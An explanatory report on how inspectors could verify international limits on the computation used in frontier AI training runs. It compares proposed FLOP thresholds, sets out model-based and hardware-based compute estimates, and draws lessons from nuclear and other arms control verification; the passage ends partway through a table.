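# Which Measurements Can Confirm Compliance with Limits on Frontier AI Training Runs

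## What a training limit covers and what has to be confirmed

A training limit is a rule that forbids training AI models with more than a stated amount of computation, or allows it only with approval. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted such limits, mostly as part of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Governments that sign such an agreement will want to know whether the others keep it. In verification, one side (the inspector) measures what the other side (the inspected party) owns and does, and judges from those measurements whether a forbidden training run has taken place. The evidence is nearly always indirect and comes from chips, electricity use, computer records and the testimony of staff.

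### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers start with random values, feed the network large quantities of data, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the parameters a little at a time until the outputs improve. Every adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of the training run. The speed of a chip or cluster of chips is measured separately, in operations per second (FLOP/s).

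A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take large-scale use of computation to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. The usual reference for comparing such chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so the capacity of a cluster of any make can be stated in H100-equivalents.

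The first large run, pre-training, gives a model its general abilities. Post-training then changes the parameters further, for instance by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). In inference, the chips use the finished model to compute replies, and the parameters stay fixed. Much of the difficulty for inspectors arises because the same chips can do all three, so a hall of busy machines may be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

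*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text so far. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and self-play, in which a system learns from contests with itself. It also classes all further training of models older than the agreement as post-training, whatever the purpose. Anthony Aguirre's definition, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, is much broader. It also includes data preparation and, if an earlier model wrote some of the data, the computation behind that model, back to the point where a human made a significant change. A developer who trains on machine-written text could therefore be under a limit by the first definition but over it by the second.

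### Why computation became the quantity to limit

A model is dangerous because of what it can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability itself. But nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it exists, and testing it afterwards may reveal a dangerous ability too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that capability tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

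Computation has three practical advantages as the quantity to limit. First, it can be counted, and developers can estimate the total before a run begins, so they can avoid exceeding the limit by accident. Second, it requires scarce equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the processors, and three firms produce the specialised memory. Third, it correlates with capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the computation behind the leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years, while those models went from curiosities to general-purpose tools.

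The correlation is the weakest of the three. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion paper by the same Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that wrote the treaty text, explains why. Researchers have established "scaling laws" that relate pre-training computation to a model's error in predicting unseen data, but nobody knows how a lower error translates into abilities such as doing AI research unaided. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving fast. MIRI concedes that its own limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods known before the agreement, will not be enough for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all cognitive tasks).

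*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the answers of 166 experts, collected between August and October 2024. They broadly wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training computation should play. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists alternatives to training computation, including benchmark scores, revenue, user numbers and parameter counts. Of these four, only the parameter count gives a regulator a figure to act on before the model exists, and it doesn't reflect how long the model is trained.

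### The limits in published proposals

The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Aguirre's figures come from "How to not build AGI", the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that contains his numerical proposals.

| Proposal | Ban on total computation | Lower level, and what starts there | Post-training | Speed or cluster size |
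|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP: advance report, approval, monitoring | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No figure | No figure | 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Licence for changes that raise capability | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
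| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: report | Fine-tuning counts towards the total | Report from 10^18 FLOP/s; cap of 10^20 on the rate behind a model's outputs |

Two entries need care. Koopmanschap and Barten class the 10^25 of Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict ban, but the original text offers it as an example of an initial ceiling whose crossing would "trigger higher scrutiny". Aguirre's speed cap also differs in kind from the others. It restricts how fast a model may run while it produces outputs, and an inspector could not check it by measuring the size of a cluster. (A further draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, combines a moratorium from 10^24 FLOP with regulation from 10^21.)

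The proposed limits differ mainly because each author hopes to prevent something different. Aguirre wants to prevent runaway superintelligence and accepts that a limit as high as his would probably not stop a human-level system capable of serious disruption. Scher and colleagues want a margin below anything dangerous. Their limit is lower than the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for post-training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it might stop people from improving them much.

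Lower limits are more cautious but harder to verify. MIRI points out that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips.

### Existing rules and the diplomatic position

Thresholds in existing law serve a different purpose from training limits. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its provider has additional duties. The developer may still train it and may later train a larger one. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act as the technology changes. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported that the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models". An earlier US executive order also contained a threshold. The academic case for such thresholds dates back to at least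 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites proposals from that year for a national registry of large models and for identity checks on computing providers' customers.

Measurement has to be more reliable for a cap agreed between rival states than for a duty under the EU rule, because a single concealed run may defeat the purpose of the agreement and no court has authority over the parties. A company that misjudges its total under the EU rule has made a filing error, and its regulator can turn to the courts.

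No government had adopted a cap of the kind in the table when Scher and colleagues published their draft in late 2025. They write that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In their final design, the two countries would inspect each other, and officials from both would have to be on site and approve in writing before any run above 10^22 FLOP could begin.

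### How a limit on totals and a limit on speed fit together

A ban on training runs above a certain amount of total compute cannot be enforced on a cluster that nobody monitors. Proposals therefore also limit how much hardware a cluster can have without being monitored, with the limit low enough that a prohibited run would take impractically long. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, which is more than all but a few individuals own and was about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.

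Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. Real workloads never reach the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation, and 50% is a good result. At 50% utilisation, the sixteen chips run at 8×10^15 FLOP/s and would take 1.25×10^8 seconds, or about four years, to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues' own estimate is two years, because they assume that the violator uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind its usual rating. Their treaty text counts every 8-bit operation in full, so using 8-bit numbers does not lower the counted total. On the same assumption, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in 7.3 days, and 10^23 FLOP, where post-training is banned, in 73 days. A group improving an existing open model on unmonitored chips would have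 to avoid detection for about ten weeks, so the limit on hardware protects much less against this than against training a new model from scratch.

*A Narrow Path* uses far larger numbers in nearly the same proportion. If its speed limits apply to clusters, a cluster running at the maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, it would take more than six years.

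All of this assumes that small clusters stay separate. Ten clusters of 16 chips working as one could finish in under five months a run that takes a single cluster four years. The treaty text forbids owners from networking chips to get around the ceiling, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research in which Google DeepMind trained a model across distant sites with about a hundredth of the data traffic previously required. How long the paired limits remain effective depends a good deal on progress in that research.

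### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into two parts, each with two steps. One part covers declared uses, which are those the inspected party has reported. The inspector has to establish that the reported run produced the model in question, and then that the run and the model satisfy the rule. For a training limit, the first step means confirming that the code, the data and the amount of computation were as stated. The second may only require comparing the total computation with the limit of 10^24, though the draft by Scher and colleagues also requires monitored runs to use only approved techniques.

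The other half concerns undeclared uses. These could take place in a data centre the inspector knows about, during hours the owner has reported as being used for something else. They could also take place in a hidden data centre or across a large, scattered collection of chips. All four parts have to succeed, because even a flawless audit of every declared run would miss a forbidden run in an unlisted building.

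Compliance can be hard to confirm even at known data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation performs 5×10^18 FLOP/s, so it completes 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours, less than 1% of a year. To rule out a violation of the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, an inspector has to account for more than 99% of the site's activity that year. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a crude check would be enough, because the same site would have to run for more than six years to reach the cap.

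Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem a little differently, treating newly made chips as a separate category. New chips must go to monitored sites, chips at those sites must not be used for a forbidden run, and anything hidden before the agreement began must be found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks. An inspected party can also refuse access. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation from such a refusal, and that an AI agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach.

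### Five tests for a measurement

Each candidate measurement has to answer the same five questions, and a good answer to one often comes at the expense of another.

A measurement can be exact without showing how dangerous a training run is. Baker and colleagues observe that robust proof that a run used fewer than X operations doesn't establish that X was the right limit. FLOP is related to danger, but only loosely, and the relationship weakens with every improvement in algorithms. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms.

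The quantity a limit restricts must be measurable, so that an inspector can get a figure with a known margin of error, using a method both sides accept. The number of operations in a training run meets this standard better than "capability" or "intent" does. However, MIRI lists unresolved ambiguities in how to count operations, and the EU has had to write its own rules to address this problem.

A measurement has to resist cheating. Baker and colleagues say it should catch states that are determined to conceal a violation, which is a much higher standard than catching careless companies. Some checks that look strict don't meet this standard. For example, a meter that stops each chip after a fixed number of operations misses a large run that someone has split into many small ones, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge of their own proposal.

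A warning helps only if somebody can act on it before the model is complete. Scher and colleagues propose that each party update its register of chips at least every 90 days. The site in the example above could finish a forbidden run in under three days. The register can still show that chips are missing, perhaps before anyone has assembled them into a cluster, but it gives no warning of a run on chips that are where they should be.

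Inspections can put secrets at risk, because a model's weights, training data and code are worth stealing, and the inspectors may come from the government that most wants them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine all the code and data of a monitored run under supervision, with a log of what they open, but would forbid them to take storage devices out. Sites with a bearing on national security could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic instruments, though inspectors would then have to trust instruments in a building that the other side controls.

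## What arms control inspectors measure, and which of it carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, known as safeguards, to confirm that states which have renounced nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. In a single year its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states. The IAEA tries to determine whether a state could have removed enough material for one bomb without inspectors noticing in time, because no inspection can prove that nobody has taken any.

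### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so neither is the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction. They are also partly conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less than 8 kg.

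The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. The estimate leaves out transport and final assembly. Plutonium metal needs little more than shaping, but used reactor fuel must first go through a chemical plant that separates out the plutonium, and low-enriched uranium must first be enriched further.

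The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets a target time for detecting diversion of each kind of material, and inspectors used these targets to decide how often to visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
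| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The targets follow the conversion times only loosely. If inspectors came once a month, a state that took plutonium metal the day after a visit could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one, so seals and cameras have to monitor the material between visits. The agency could allow more time where it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times but lists no standard intervals. Inspectors now plan their visits for each state separately, after analysing how that state could acquire a significant quantity.

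Inspectors rarely measure every container, so they decide in advance how likely they want to be to find a diversion of a given size. The 2022 glossary gives 90%, 50% and 20% as the common levels, where the 2001 edition had only 90% and 20%. The number of containers to check, n, comes from a short formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans, so D is 4. Inspectors need to check 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 32 cans for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. The formula assumes the instruments never mistake an empty can for a full one. Catching a thief who takes a little from many cans requires finer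 measurements.

Inspectors also limit false alarms, because every apparent loss needs an investigation. The 2001 edition puts the probability of reporting a loss when none has occurred at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical value. With the same instruments, a stricter limit on false alarms makes real losses harder to detect.

### Material accountancy

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping, which it calls nuclear material accountancy. The operator of a plant divides it into areas and does the following for each one:

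1. Measure the stock at the start of the period.
2. Add everything that arrives or that the plant produces.
3. Subtract everything that leaves. The result is the amount that the books say should be there.
4. Measure the stock at the end of the period and subtract it from the book figure.

The remainder is the material unaccounted for. Inspectors check the records and measure a sample of the material themselves.

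In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the remainder should be zero, because inspectors can count the assemblies. A plant that handles powders, liquids or gases almost never gets zero. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some material sticks to the insides of pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate the amount.

The measurement error grows with the size of the plant, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The IAEA expects a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel to close its balance with a standard deviation of 1%. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 215 kg at the end. Its records imply that it should have 250 kg, so 35 kg is unaccounted for, enough for four bombs. But the standard deviation is 1% of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg, so the discrepancy is less than half a standard deviation and is no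 evidence of theft.

If someone took 8 kg from this plant, the expected discrepancy would rise by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the theft about 6% of the time. A theft would have to reach about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, to have a 90% chance of being detected. The annual balance alone could detect an 8 kg loss with that probability only if the plant handled no more than about 270 kg a year. Real plants do show large discrepancies. In 2005 the accounts of Britain's Sellafield site showed 29.6 kg of plutonium missing, and the authorities said that no material had actually been lost.

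Inspectors respond by splitting plants into smaller areas, drawing up balances more often, and adding seals, cameras and radiation detectors. More frequent balances don't remove systematic errors, such as those of a badly calibrated scale, which go in the same direction every time. Accountancy also can't find material that was never recorded. After the discovery of undeclared activities in some states in the 1990s, the agency obtained wider rights of access under an additional protocol, so that it could judge whether a declaration was complete as well as correct.

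### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, shows how negotiators can turn a length of time into limits that inspectors can measure. The aim was that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which would give other governments time to respond. This period is the breakout time. Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the main limits:

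- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 until 2031. Power reactors can use this, while a bomb needs about 90%.
- It could keep no more than 202 kg of uranium at that level, also until 2031.
- It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, until 2026.

A rough calculation with the standard enrichment formula shows that, under the combined limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce a significant quantity. The permitted stock contained only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of that quantity, so the rest would have had to come from natural uranium. Producing the full quantity takes about 4,400 separative work units, the usual measure of enrichment effort, if the waste from the natural uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Divided among 5,060 centrifuges, that is 0.87 units each, roughly what an IR-1 does in a year.

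Relaxing any of the limits shortens the time. With about 840 kg in stock instead of 202 kg, the work falls to some 1,460 units and the time to four months. With enough uranium already at 60%, only about 60 units of work remain, and the same centrifuges could do it in less than a week. Twice as many centrifuges would halve each of these times. (The calculation ignores the time needed to rearrange the machines.)

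The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) states that the nuclear agreement's limits would have kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, provided Iran used only its declared enrichment plants. An earlier version of the paper notes that the agreement did not itself require a one-year breakout time. Iran had to comply with limits on its uranium stockpile, enrichment level and centrifuges, and other governments estimated that these limits would keep breakout time at a year. The estimate covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and building a weapon would have taken additional time. A secret plant would have made the estimate wrong, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that IAEA and US officials said they were confident they could detect a breakout.

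The Iran nuclear deal broke down politically before Iran exceeded its limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and the IAEA still found Iran within the limits in February 2019. Iran began to exceed them that July, and the inspectors measured and reported the breaches. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at probably less than one week, according to the website Legis1.

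The measurements failed later, when inspectors lost access. Iran ended the special monitoring under the 2015 deal in February 2021, and it shut inspectors out of most sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. UN sanctions returned that September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. It describes the 2015 deal as defunct.

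With inspectors shut out of Iran's nuclear sites, they cannot establish where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, or rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, according to an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that stock contains more than ten significant quantities. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that satellites are no substitute for access on the ground. Even if inspectors return, a new inventory will show only what is there now, and they will have to reconstruct what left in the meantime.

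### Counting missiles, and a ban without inspectors

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited weapons instead of materials. Each side could deploy at most 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying at most 1,550 warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists identifying each missile and bomber by number, and they reported movements in between. Inspectors could visit the other side's bases up to 18 times a year, where they could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

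Under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage didn't count at all. The system worked because missiles, submarines and bombers are large and have no civilian use, but it also depended on both governments being willing to take part. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. An AI agreement could borrow the treaty's numbered lists of weapons and short-notice visits by listing and inspecting chips, but a list of chips doesn't show what they have computed.

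The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. What it forbids depends largely on purpose, so a state may grow a dangerous microbe for vaccine research but not for a weapon, and the same fermenters can serve both. A tiny sample can grow into a large stock, so inspectors would have no significant quantity to look for. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a very large weapons programme.

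Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspection is harder when equipment has both civilian and military uses, but not impossible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors visit civilian chemical plants with lists of particular chemicals and declared quantities to check.

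### Is there a scarce input that inspectors can control?

Advanced chips meet this condition for now, since governments could track them from the few factories that make them. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors should be able to match numbered chips to a register exactly, as they can with stored fuel assemblies, whereas plutonium measurements at a large reprocessing plant have an error of tens of kilograms.

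The significant quantity is harder to carry over to AI. A bomb takes a certain amount of uranium-235 whether a state waits a week or ten years, but chips can be reused, so the number needed for a training run depends on how long they operate. At 50% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 63 H100-years, or 63 chips for a year or 760 for a month. An inspector who finds 63 chips missing therefore needs to know when they disappeared. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need 63,000 chips for a year, and a gap of that size in the register would be hard to overlook.

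One objection to the nuclear analogy is that each bomb needs its own fissile material, while a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. Controls on chips may prevent a forbidden training run, and they can limit how many copies of a model run at once, but they can't recall a model that has already spread.

### Does the activity leave a physical signature?

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and leave traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles, whose isotopes can reveal what the plant has processed. The results can contradict what a country has declared. In early 2023 the IAEA reported finding uranium enriched to 84% in Iran. Iran was openly enriching to 60% and called the higher figure an unintended fluctuation.

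AI training only partly meets this condition. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which helps an inspector find the building but not tell training from inference. After a training run ends, the chips hold no trace comparable to the uranium particles, and the remaining evidence is mostly in logs and files that the owner could alter or delete. No established test can determine from a finished model how many operations were used to train it.

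### Does physics set the conversion time?

The IAEA could publish the same conversion times in 2001 and 2022 because the underlying chemistry and metallurgy had hardly changed. The time a cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP can be calculated in a similar way, from the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. But better algorithms keep changing the capability that a given amount of computation can produce. Estimating AI breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach a capability agreed to be dangerous, therefore requires forecasting research progress as well as counting chips.

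Nuclear breakout times can have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* notes that Iran could dilute its enriched uranium and remove its centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from enriching to 60% and running advanced ones. A one-year breakout time might therefore no longer be achievable. In AI the problem can be wider, because a published algorithm shortens the time for everyone who reads about it.

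### Can inspectors separate peaceful from forbidden use?

Uranium enrichment is a partial precedent for AI training. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but the two products differ, and a sample shows which one the plant has made. Chips can switch between training and inference without leaving a comparable sample. A permitted training run can also become a forbidden one by continuing. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, nothing about the chips or the code has to change when the total passes from 9×10^23 to 1.1×10^24, so an inspector who sees only the equipment can't tell whether the run has crossed the limit. The inspector could instead try to account for all the computing time in a data centre, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium.

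This makes AI look more like biology than nuclear energy, and it is probably the strongest reason to distrust the nuclear comparison. But a frontier training run still needs far more specialised equipment than a small biological laboratory does. How long that remains true depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires. If the amount falls far enough, inspectors will have as little to look for as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

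### Who would inspect whom

Other doubts about the analogy are political. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. An AI agreement would need the United States and China to accept inspection of their most valuable facilities. New START is the closer precedent, but its inspections ended when relations between the parties worsened. Most countries could give up highly enriched uranium at little economic cost, whereas a training limit would require the leading developers to give up something they expect to be very profitable.

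Supporters of an AI agreement can accept much of this and still use the inspectors' methods. Sampling formulas, seals and agreed false alarm rates work for chips and computer records as well as for uranium, if both sides first agree what counts as a significant amount. These methods don't address the security risk of opening sites to inspection. A government that declares all its data centres to a rival also gives that rival a list of targets. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes.

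## Calculating the computation used by a training run

An inspector can calculate the total computation of a training run in two ways and compare the results. One calculation uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods for companies that need to know whether a model has passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains them in more detail. Outside experts wrote this study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

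### Estimating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of these models, the total is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Repeated data counts every time. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

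The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to reduce the model's error, takes four more. It uses one multiplication and one addition to find how the error depends on the parameter, and one more of each to find how the error depends on the input, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer. If a developer freezes some of the parameters, the chips can skip two of the six operations for those parameters.

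The formula omits most of the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention adds a fraction of roughly the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, where the width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,000. Only about 5% of its training used the very long texts. Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP for this model from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a full calculation. (The guidelines compare the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, apparently by mistake. Read literally, they would class a model with a few thousand parameters as large.)

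Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6×10^25 with all of them, which is 18 times too high. An inspector who knows only the size of the finished file therefore can't use this method for these models.

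### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the inspector applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of its examples, the European Commission starts from a developer's figure of 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

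Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because chip counts and running times reveal less about a company's methods than the model's design and dataset size do. The method also works for any training technique. But a total for the whole cluster doesn't show what each operation was for, which is a problem when a rule counts only some kinds of work.

### One run calculated both ways

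Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and every parameter is active. The model formula gives

6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

The developer uses 16,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4×10^18 FLOP/s,

so the run takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. It passes 10^24 FLOP in less than two days and 10^25 after 18 days.

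An inspector who knows only that 16,000 chips were busy for 65 days has to assume a utilisation and a number format. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%. With 8-bit numbers, the peak speed doubles. The inspector's estimate could be any of these:

| Assumed utilisation | Total at the 16-bit peak speed | Total at the 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
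| 20% | 1.8×10^25 FLOP | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 7.2×10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 5.4×10^25 FLOP | 1.1×10^26 FLOP |
| 100%, which no real run reaches | 9.0×10^25 FLOP | 1.8×10^26 FLOP |

The plausible estimates differ by a factor of six. The utilisation and the peak speed also have to be for the same number format. Chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak are running at 20% of their 8-bit peak, so combining the 40% with the 8-bit speed gives twice the true total. When a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

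The last row is useful because it doesn't depend on the developer's account of its efficiency. These chips could not have performed 10^27 FLOP in 65 days in either format, so the chip count and the dates would be enough to confirm compliance with a limit that high. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the inspector would also need to know the number format and perhaps the utilisation.

### When the two estimates disagree

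Suppose the developer declares the same model and data, but according to records the 16,000 chips were busy for 130 days. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed 7.2×10^25 FLOP, twice the declared amount. The developer may have achieved only 20% utilisation, or the chips may have been used half the time for something else, such as training an undeclared model.

If the records show only 20 days, the chips would have had to run at 130% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible. With 8-bit numbers, they would have had to run at 65% of their 8-bit peak, a little above the usual range. If the developer didn't use 8-bit numbers, it must have misstated the model, the data, the number of chips or the dates.

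A total calculated from chip utilisation can differ from the model formula's total even when a developer reports honestly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. If the utilisation figure includes the repeated work, the total is a third higher than the formula's. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count this work, so an inspector has to ask how they measured utilisation.

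Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by an average factor of about 1.4 across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. They would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a company had broken the reporting rules. That threshold is too lenient for a training limit, because if the hardware total is ten times the declared total, the chips could have trained nine more models of the same size. Even a factor of two leaves room for one more. An inspector should ask for an explanation well before the gap reaches a factor of ten. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inspected party supplies the figures for both and can make them match.

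Erben and colleagues would combine the two estimates into one official figure, but they use the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. If the estimates are 8×10^24 and 1.3×10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^24, which is below it. A treaty would have to specify which mean to use, or use the higher estimate instead.

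### What counts towards the total

A finished model may depend on far more computation than its main training run used. Under the AI Act, the total includes activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and making synthetic data (training data written by another model). The European Commission generalizes this into a rule that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count only computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state.

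| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Not counted | Not counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not counted if other models could use the data |
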